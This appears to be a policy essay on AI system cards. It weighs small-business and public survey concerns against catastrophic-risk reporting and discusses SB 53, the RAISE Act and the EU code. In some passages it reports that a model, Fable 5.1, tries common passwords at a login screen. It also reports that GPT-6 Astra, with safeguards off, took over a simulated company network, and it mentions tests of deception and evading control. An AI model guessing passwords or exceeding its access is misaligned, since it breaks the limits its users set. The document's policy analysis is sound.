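In the previous year's survey, the banks asked firms a single open question about whether they were using or planning to use AI, and for what. More than 8,500 firms replied. Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, sorted through the replies at the San Francisco Fed and found that hundreds of owners had also volunteered opinions. A precision machine shop, which has to make perfect parts, wrote that AI "still gets a lot of questions wrong". Another firm objected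 to terms that would give an AI company rights over confidential client data, and noted that its profession has its own rules on how long to keep records and when to destroy them. Several health practices cited patient privacy law, and one couldn't find a compliant tool that a small practice could afford.

Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues don't count the concerns, so the replies don't show how common each one is. But the questions about data are specific. For example, an owner who must destroy client files on schedule needs to know when the AI company deletes its copy. A test of whether the model has memorised personal information wouldn't answer that.

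Some owners also never chose to adopt AI. One complained that their bookkeeping software had added AI features that users couldn't turn off. Developers publish model cards for people choosing a model, so this owner would not see one and would need to hear from the bookkeeping company.

In two surveys by financial companies, data ranks at least as high as accuracy. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) covers 1,256 participants in the bank's own small-business programme, who may have more support than most owners. Bluevine (2026), which sells banking services to small firms, surveyed 942 owners online. It didn't weight the results, and it uses them to promote its platform.

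| Survey | Who answered | What they were reporting | Accuracy | Data security or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of Small Businesses | UK small firms | Concerns about AI | 54% | 39% |
| Federal Reserve Banks | 2,203 US firms using AI, September to November 2025 | Challenges experienced | 46% | 28% |
| Federal Reserve Banks | 810 US firms planning to use AI, same dates | Challenges experienced | 25% | 29% |
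| Goldman Sachs | AI users in its programme, January to February 2026 | Challenges faced | No figure given | 50% |
| Bluevine | 942 US owners, April 2026 | Barriers to deeper use | 31% | 33% |

Bluevine's two-point difference is within its margin of error. The Federal Reserve Banks found that accuracy ranked first among firms already using AI, and the British federation found that it ranked first among small firms generally. The Federal Reserve figures deserve more weight than the two companies' figures, because the banks surveyed a wide range of firms and weighted the answers to match the country's small businesses. Data security is a leading concern in every set of figures. Liability is harder to rank because only the British figures include it.

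### Polls on extreme risks

National polls from autumn 2026 show that customers do care about the risks developers test for. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at the university, said that people were even more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Tests of dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks directly address this fear of misuse.

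A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found similar views a week later. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many gave that priority to protecting workers, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

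The alignment and monitoring tests that fill much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards are about human control. Most Americans apparently consider human control very important, even if few would recognise it in a chart of monitor performance. These polls are therefore evidence for keeping extreme risks in safety disclosures. They are weaker evidence about who should do the testing. The 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent standards, while most of the results in a system card come from the developer's own tests.

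CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, Democrats were more likely to call the risks of AI very serious (53%) than Independents (45%) or Republicans (29%).

Some of the difference between these polls and Anthropic's surveys may be a real change of opinion, since Anthropic collected its answers in late 2025. By the following autumn, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. But Pew Research Center had already found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

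### Why the ranking changes

Existential risk was a concern for 6.7% of people in Anthropic's interviews and 73% in the Quinnipiac poll. The people and dates differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. Anthropic's interviewees, who were Claude users, mentioned whatever came to mind, an average of 2.3 concerns each. Quinnipiac asked about human survival directly, so respondents only had to agree. Neither number is the true level of concern, but the open question is better evidence of what people think about when they use AI, and the direct question gives a better idea of how many would object if a developer stopped testing for catastrophes.

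The response scale matters even when the subject is the same. *What worries people about AI* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports that 82% of 1,519 US adults polled in September 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about AI taking jobs. Two months later, the Public Record's figure was 64%. Verasight measured the level of concern about each issue, whereas respondents to the Public Record first marked the harms that concerned them, so someone with a mild worry could easily skip an item. Verasight's highest figure was 86%, for misinformation in AI output, but only 58% were very or extremely concerned about it.

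People also answer differently when asked about society than when asked about their own lives. In Pew Research Center's survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. A shop owner might choose "accuracy" on a form about business problems, then tell a pollster that the government's priority should be human control of AI. These answers are consistent because one concerns the owner's business and the other concerns national policy.

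Firms' worries also seem to change once they use AI. Among firms that used AI, 46% reported accuracy problems, compared with 25% of firms that only planned to use it. Concerns about data were about equally common in the two groups, at 28% and 29% respectively. One explanation is that firms discover wrong answers by using the tool, but can't learn from using it what the provider does with their data. If so, a disclosure about data could be useful even to long-standing customers. The comparison is limited, though, because the two groups are different firms, and those that hadn't started using AI had little chance to encounter its errors.

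The public's larger fears, by contrast, were less common among people who used AI at work every day. In the Public Record, 54% of these daily users worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Cognitive dependency worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never used AI there. Those who worried about dependency were also less likely to be dependent. When Anthropic asked how disrupted people would feel if AI disappeared tomorrow, about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

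The 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list. Using AI may have eased their worries, but Anthropic favours the explanation that less worried people adopt it sooner. Yet 74% of these daily users wanted the government involved in AI, about the same as the 71% in the population as a whole, so they don't seem to think their own good experience makes rules unnecessary.

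### From a worry to a request

People often keep using products that worry them. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found in August that many Americans were using AI regularly, including for questions about health and household budgets, despite high levels of concern. In Goldman Sachs' survey, half of the firms using AI had faced concerns about data, and 93% said AI had been good for business.

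Knowing what people worry about is also not enough to know what remedy they want. Someone who fears wrong answers might want a published error rate, a warning next to doubtful claims, a refund for mistakes, or a better model. Only the error rate belongs in a safety disclosure. The 38% of British owners who complained about opaque training come closest to asking for information, but even they might be satisfied by a law on what developers may train on.

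Neither Anthropic nor the Federal Reserve Banks asked people what a safety disclosure should contain, and the federation's published figures don't include such a question. The policy proposal for standard model cards came from the federation, not from survey responses. These surveys can therefore identify subjects that matter to users and small firms, but they can't show whether people want a document about those subjects or would prefer it to the current cards. Finding out would require a survey that shows people examples and asks which one would change what they buy or how carefully they check the output.

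The kind of assurance that could work depends on the cause of the harm. Testers can try to reproduce a model's mistakes, but customers need a commitment from the company about deleting records, and they need contracts or the law to settle who pays for a mistaken refund.

Job loss, the public's leading fear, doesn't fit any of these. A developer can report that its model drafts contracts well, and some readers will take that as a warning. But the developer can't promise anything in a system card about whether law firms will hire fewer junior lawyers, because each firm decides that for itself. Governments can soften the effects of job loss, but doing so doesn't assure people that a model is safe.

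| Concern | What the cards report | What could assure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Error tests on hard cases and checks for false reports of finished work, but no everyday error rate | A model test |
| Data handling | Whether attackers can extract private data, but little on storage, staff access or deletion | A company commitment, with a law to enforce it |
| Legal liability | Nothing on who pays for a mistake | A law, or a contract |
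| Intellectual property and opaque training | Descriptions of training data that vary in detail between developers | A company commitment and a law |
| Job loss | Scores on coding, office and legal tasks, which don't predict employment | No disclosure |
| Dependency and lost skills | OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance | A model test for emotional reliance; for lost skills, no disclosure at release, because they take time to appear |
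| Misinformation | Tests on elections and on repeating falsehoods | A model test for the model's own output, and a law for deepfakes |
| Child safety | Tests of replies to teenagers (OpenAI) and of refusals to help abusers (Anthropic) | A model test, plus a company commitment on age limits |
| Malicious use | Extensive tests on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks | A model test, plus a company commitment to maintain safeguards |
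| Too much restriction | Anthropic's check that its cyber filters don't block legitimate work | A model test |
| Loss of human control | Extensive tests of deception, ignored limits and monitoring | A model test, though an incomplete one, and a law requiring outside checks |

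## The case for keeping disclosures aimed at catastrophic risk

Someone can accept that users worry most about wrong answers and still want system cards to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On this view, a safety disclosure should help outsiders judge whether a developer ought to release a model at all, so most of it should deal with the worst things the model might do. Supporters can agree that wrong answers do harm but argue that customers, reviewers and rival companies will expose them anyway.

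The view that disclosures should stay aimed at catastrophic risk is easier to find in frameworks and laws than in essays. Developers' frameworks base release decisions on dangerous abilities, not error rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, ties the level of detail in documentation and reporting to the size of the "systemic risk". The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* uses that term for risks that come specifically from the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

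### Four arguments

The shop can refund a customer whom its chatbot misled, and the developer can correct the model in the next version, but neither remedy works once an engineered disease has started to spread. The EU code counts difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk, along with harm that moves faster than anyone can respond. A warning before release matters more when the harm can't be corrected afterwards, even if that harm is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, takes its title from the same reasoning, that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. But irreversible harm isn't always catastrophic. A death after a chatbot mishandles a conversation about suicide is also permanent, so this argument supports the mental health tests that the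 cards already include as well.

The second argument is that a catastrophe would harm people who never chose the product. A patient whose hospital loses its systems to an AI-run attack may never have opened a chatbot. That patient has no contract with the developer, gets nothing in exchange for the risk and can't avoid it by switching to a competitor. Regulators and independent experts have to read the disclosure on the patient's behalf. The shop's customers didn't choose its chatbot either, and a wrong answer about returns can cost them money, but they at least know which shop to complain to.

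Third, outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and little technical information. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Waiting for the public version doesn't solve the problem, because its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. Evaluators with poor access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so the developer's own report may be the best evidence available.

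Outsiders can run these tests if the developer invites them in and lends them a version of the model without safeguards, but the developer decides who gets in, how much they see and for how long. Developers also control what outsiders can learn about data handling, because outsiders can't see what a company stores or deletes. If this control is a reason for disclosure, it applies to customer records as much as to weapons.

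The fourth argument is that the market gives developers more reason to reduce everyday errors than to test for catastrophic risks. Users who keep getting bad answers can move to a competitor, so developers already have a commercial reason to reduce errors and advertise their progress, as they do with benchmark scores. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because it is worse at helping to make a weapon. Without public pressure or a legal duty, developers would have less reason to test for that risk or publish the results. What developers told Reuel and colleagues about their reporting priorities fits this account.

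### Cyberattack tests in autumn 2026

The strongest current evidence for the view comes from cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

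OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model even when only the company's own staff use it. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. So OpenAI considered the model dangerous enough to contain before it had any customers who could complain or switch to another product.

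On 1 December, about three months after Astra's release, the UK institute published its own results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). The test used AISI's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told each model to take control of the research division's computers and gave it no other guidance. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker test network, did so in three of ten attempts.

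The December test overstates the danger to a real company in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody defending it. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test is good evidence of what the models can do without safeguards, but weak evidence of how often a criminal would succeed with the versions on sale.

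Even so, the finding matters to the shop owner as a possible victim rather than as a customer. After the report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A disclosure covering only wrong answers, data handling and refunds would have left out a good reason to do so.

### An illustrative sum

Supporters often compare risks by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a billion people use AI and each loses $10 a year to its errors, for a total of $10 billion a year. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is also $10 billion a year. These figures are invented, but they show how a catastrophe that is unlikely in any given year can count for as much as errors that happen every day.

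The break-even probability is the users' total yearly loss divided by the loss a catastrophe would cause. A small change in the assumptions is enough to change whether catastrophe or everyday harm to users has the larger expected loss.

| Loss per user per year | Total for a billion users | Yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss that would equal it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 billion | 0.01% |
| $10 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
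| $100 | $100 billion | 1% |

Someone who thinks that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% and that everyday errors cost users $10 each should worry ten times as much about the catastrophe as about the errors. If the chance is 0.01%, the everyday errors are ten times worse. Nobody knows the actual chance. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. But the survey asked about AI that reaches human-level intelligence, not about any particular year, and extinction would cost far more than the $10 trillion assumed here. AISI's test shows what a model can do in an attack, but not how many people will try one or get past the safeguards, so it doesn't provide the yearly chance either.

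The total also doesn't show who loses the money. An average loss of $10 could mean that a million people lose $10,000 each and everyone else loses nothing. Some of that million might lose their savings or their businesses, and "everyday" would be a misleading word for their losses. But users get something in return for the risk, and some can recover their money. A $10 trillion loss shared equally among eight billion people would come to $1,250 each, including people who had never used AI, and no developer could repay it. Someone who gives extra weight to losses that fall on bystanders, or that nobody can compensate, should put the catastrophe first even when the two totals are equal.

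The better use of a page in a disclosure depends on how much harm the page prevents, not just on the size of the risk it covers. Disclosure could easily do less to reduce the larger risk. Suppose publishing weapons and cyber tests led to precautions that cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%. That would be worth $1 billion a year. Publishing error rates would be worth just as much if it helped users avoid a tenth of their losses.

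### What the law asks for

Lawmakers in California and New York have largely adopted the view that disclosures should put catastrophic risk first. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, and uses transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

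In the text kept by the AI law archive AGORA, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

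- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Together, the billion users in the calculation lose $10 billion a year, ten times the threshold. These losses would not count toward it because they come from many separate mistakes rather than a single incident of these kinds.

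SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before or when releasing one, every developer must publish its own web address and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their safety frameworks. Developers may put all of this in a system card. The shop owner could use the card to check whether the developer intends the model for customer service and allows that use. SB 53 doesn't require the card to include an error rate, a retention period for customer records or a statement of who pays for mistakes.

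The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the developer's own framework. It doesn't cover exaggerated claims about accuracy, although other laws might. Some of the most sensitive information isn't public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which are exempt from public-records requests. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

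New York's RAISE Act is very similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), used the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, the same computing and revenue thresholds, and the same list of facts to publish. But developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states set a 24-hour limit when lives are in imminent danger.

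Neither state's law covers the firm that sells the shop its chatbot. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the New York act. California's definition likewise covers only those who train a frontier model. Yet the chatbot firm writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to the customer database and decides which filters to switch on.

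The EU code treats specialists and businesses as separate audiences. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks: weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which goes beyond the American definitions, covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Hallucination and unreliable performance appear in the chapter only as possible sources of systemic risk. Privacy is one of the examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks. The chapter's lead drafters wrote it with only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

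Those companies send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and only to the extent needed. A customer's wish to know the error rate wouldn't be enough to require one.

The transparency chapter is more useful to deployers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers who sign the chapter commit to giving relevant information to businesses that plan to build the model into their own systems. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training data and energy use among the contents of the standard form. The firm that sells the chatbot could ask for this information, but the shop probably could not unless it built its own system, and the shop's customers have no such right under the code.

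| Rule | Risks it names | What an ordinary user would learn | Who receives more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Contact route, release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, plus a summary of catastrophic-risk results from large developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | The same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
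| EU code, safety chapter | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | A summary of risk results and safeguards, if systemic risk makes it necessary | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code, transparency chapter | No specific list | Nothing that the developer must publish | Businesses building on the model, and the AI Office on request |

These laws and codes have a weakness even for people who prioritize catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53. If a company leaves a bad result out of its summary, a reader has little chance of noticing.

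A regulator that could inspect the evidence itself would depend less on a public summary, which would weaken one reason for filling the public card with catastrophic-risk results. Outside researchers would still want those results, partly to check the regulator's judgement.

### Whether users notice errors

The market argument works only if users can tell good answers from bad ones. They usually can when code crashes or a chatbot gets a shop's opening hours wrong. But someone who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may not be able to judge the answer, and may learn it was wrong only when a penalty arrives a year later. Economists call a product like this a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example. Markets for such products often rely on inspections, guarantees or professional licences as well as customers' choices.

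The surveys show that users notice at least some errors and that many firms keep using AI despite them. Those firms may find that the benefits outweigh the errors, see no better alternative, or consider changing supplier too much trouble. None of the surveys measures how often users leave a developer because of mistakes, so they don't show that unreliable developers lose customers.

Competition may even push developers towards the wrong improvements. If users punish only the errors they see, a developer gains more from fixing obvious mistakes than subtle ones, and a confident tone may hide the subtle ones better. A user who trusted the made-up game tests in Anthropic's card would have had no reason to complain. Data leaks can be even harder to notice, because the person harmed may never find out which company caused the leak.

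Some customers also can't easily switch. The owner who couldn't turn off the AI features in their bookkeeping software could avoid them only by switching to different software. Owners who can switch still have to guess whether another model makes fewer mistakes on the same kind of work. The market argument therefore partly supports publishing error rates, since customers can't favor the more reliable model without knowing which one it is. Supporters of the present cards can reply that independent reviewers could publish the comparison instead, which would answer the objection if the reviewers tested work like the shop's.

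### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

Critics also charge, as the *Nature* editorial did in 2023, that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

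Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated statements about AI's risks and benefits. The third experiment asked everyone whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

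Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They expected the two kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened.

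The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public concern, but they can't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

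*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study to call the distraction claim simply untrue. That goes too far, because survey participants can give every risk a ten, while a developer has limited testers, computing power and time before release. Time spent on one test may not be available for another. The experiments also asked about harms to society, not about wrong answers to customers or the storage of their records.

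Only the developers could provide evidence on budgets. The best test would compare what they spent on each kind of evaluation before and after they adopted their safety frameworks. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias has declined, which is consistent with catastrophic-risk evaluations crowding out other kinds but could have other causes. Catastrophic-risk evaluations could also help ordinary customers, since a test for deception built with catastrophe in mind can reveal false reports that matter to them.

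People who care most about catastrophe may have their own reason to want disclosures to cover ordinary harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They were testing campaign messages, and a safety report has a different purpose. But public support could help keep laws such as SB 53 in place, and voters may support disclosure more strongly if it also covers harms they recognise from their own lives.

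How much the two aims compete depends on what a developer would have to add. A new study of everyday errors would require testers and computing power, and the developer might divert some of both from other work. OpenAI had already measured Astra's factual errors and could have added a sentence about the improvement to its safety overview. Stating how long the company keeps customer records requires no model testing, so it wouldn't take biologists or security researchers away from their work.

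## The case for rebuilding disclosures around users' concerns

A customer who hears that a banking app is safe will probably assume that it shows the right balance and keeps strangers out of the account. People who want to rebuild AI safety disclosures think developers should use "safe" in the same everyday sense. They would open each disclosure with wrong answers, customers' data and responsibility for harm, and give extreme risks a shorter section. They can defend this order without believing that a catastrophe is unlikely, by arguing that specialists will find the weapons tests wherever the developer puts them, while a shop owner has nowhere else to learn what the developer knows about ordinary failures.

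Different groups have argued for parts of this. The EvalEval Coalition, a research network that includes Reuel and colleagues, wants developers to publish much more about AI's effects on people. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls for tests of what happens to people who use AI repeatedly over time. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue that AI testing should become more like the testing of medicines and cars. American consumer groups have also drafted a law.

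### Harm that builds up in ordinary use

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student gradually comes to depend on the companion for comfort and decisions. The usual tests miss this for three reasons. Most of them grade single replies, so they can't detect effects that build up over time. They also treat all users alike, although models adapt their replies to who the user seems to be. Finally, they measure the model's words rather than how those words change the user, so a tester can flag a manipulative sentence without knowing whether it would manipulate anyone.

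Developers have addressed part of this criticism since 2024, for example through OpenAI's long simulated conversations. But a simulated user can't become lonely, so these tests still measure only the model's replies. Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to study real people, including whether they follow the AI's suggestions and how their beliefs change. If a study links a pattern in the replies to harm in users, developers can test for that pattern cheaply.

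Some harms to users are as serious as a death. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) begins with Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after repeatedly confiding in ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI, and seven other plaintiffs followed. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes tests of five therapy characters on Character.AI, several of which encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals. Five characters on one platform are too few to establish how common the problem is, but the results show why a parent might consider it a safety matter.

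### What readers take "safe" to mean

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra does not cover factual errors, so someone reading it to decide whether to trust ChatGPT with a tax question could conclude that OpenAI had found nothing worth reporting. People who favour rebuilding disclosures would call this omission misleading, even if every sentence in the overview is true. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* makes a related criticism, arguing that readers of the best cards can follow the reasoning from a test to a risk rating and then to the decision to release. It says that with weaker cards, public confidence can come to depend on fluent safety language instead of the evidence.

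Attorneys general already use the word "safety" broadly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* announced a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about chatbots that harm vulnerable people. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the officials were worried about outputs that flatter users or encourage delusions, and asked for safety tests, recall procedures, named executives responsible for the problem, and on-screen warnings where people type.

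A developer could instead give the document a narrower title and state what it leaves out, which would take much less work than rebuilding it. This would avoid misleading readers, but the shop owner would still have no answers. The case for rebuilding therefore depends mostly on whether users need the information and whether anyone else could supply it.

### What only the developer knows

Reuel and colleagues rated how much detail each report gave on a subject, from 0 if it didn't cover the subject to 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to interpret the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The way the researchers searched for outside studies inflates that difference, but the developers' average is still low on this scale. On leaks of personal information, Anthropic averaged 0.11, OpenAI 0.47 and Google 1.27.

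Developers also have the best record of how people use their products, while an outside tester would have to guess what people ask. Public collections of chatbot conversations contain millions of exchanges, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the people who contribute them may not be typical. Researchers have already combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the same users to study their emotional wellbeing. A developer could similarly sample real bookkeeping or customer-service questions.

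Popularity doesn't seem to make developers disclose more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found almost no relation between a model's downloads and how often its model card mentioned safety and governance terms. The sample included only popular models, and counting keywords is a crude measure of quality, but the result doesn't support the hope that customers' choices alone will produce better disclosures.

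### An outline of a rebuilt disclosure

A disclosure organised around the shop owner's decisions could have seven headings.

| Heading | What the owner would learn | Does the developer already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by common task | How often the model is wrong in customer service, bookkeeping, health questions and so on | Partly: it has the conversations, but someone must check the answers |
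| Behaviour when unsure | How often the model admits doubt, asks a question or guesses | Partly, from its honesty tests |
| What happens to your data | Storage time, use in training, staff access, sharing and deletion, for each product | Yes for its own services, but not for a deployer's |
| Known failures | Specific faults, what triggers them and what a user can do | Yes, for faults it has found |
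| Changes since the last version | What improved, what got worse and which earlier figures were wrong | Yes, where it ran the same tests on both versions |
| Who answers for harm | Where to complain, what the developer's terms promise and what they exclude | Partly: it knows its own terms, but deployers' contracts and the courts settle the rest |
| Extreme risks | A page on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with a link to the full results | Yes |

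Disclosures should give a separate error rate for each task because an average can hide a high rate on tasks where mistakes are costly. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a month. It gets 1% of 900 delivery questions wrong and 12% of 100 refund questions. The overall error rate is only 2.1%, but 12 of the 21 mistakes concern refunds. An owner who knew both rates could have an employee check the 100 refund replies and catch more than half of the errors.

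Rebuilding disclosures around users' concerns is difficult because good tests may not exist. Weidinger and colleagues favour testing real-world performance but concede that many concerns have no valid, reliable evaluation. Publishing a precise but unsound error rate could be worse than publishing none, because the owner might stop checking. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk uses such as medicine, law, education and finance. Consumer Reports (2026) makes a similar case for finance in a white paper that draws on a survey of 4,073 US adults, arguing that consumer protection hasn't kept up with AI's spread into credit decisions, fraud detection and investment advice.

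Some failures appear only after release, as they do with medicines. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a US database of reported vaccine side effects. It helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. A disclosure could mark some headings "not yet measured" and fill them in as reports arrive. The attorneys general asked for something close to this. According to 9to5Mac, their demands included published incident logs and response times, and notices to users who had seen dangerous or misleading output.

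The entries on known failures should be specific enough to act on. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developer tested or when the model fails. Anthropic already has the evidence for a more useful entry on Fable 5.1, which might read, "If the model reaches a login screen without login details, it may try common passwords. Give it access only to the accounts it needs."

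Publishing a model's faults can also help people who want to exploit them. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which deals with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, points out that offenders can use a model card to find a poorly protected model. A developer could reasonably publish faults that users can guard against and withhold details that would mainly help attackers. It would have to explain what kind of information it had withheld, because otherwise it could easily use security as an excuse to hide other faults.

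The last heading raises the worry that rare disasters would get less attention. So far, lack of space hasn't forced developers to choose between covering disasters and covering users' concerns. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment in June 2024, while the card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 in April 2026. Anthropic could keep every weapons test and still put a page on refunds and records before those results. Testers' time is more limited, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to evaluate favours some issues at the expense of others. A sensible safeguard would be to require developers to keep the full catastrophic-risk results public, so that a one-page summary couldn't replace them.

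### Keeping it from becoming an advertisement

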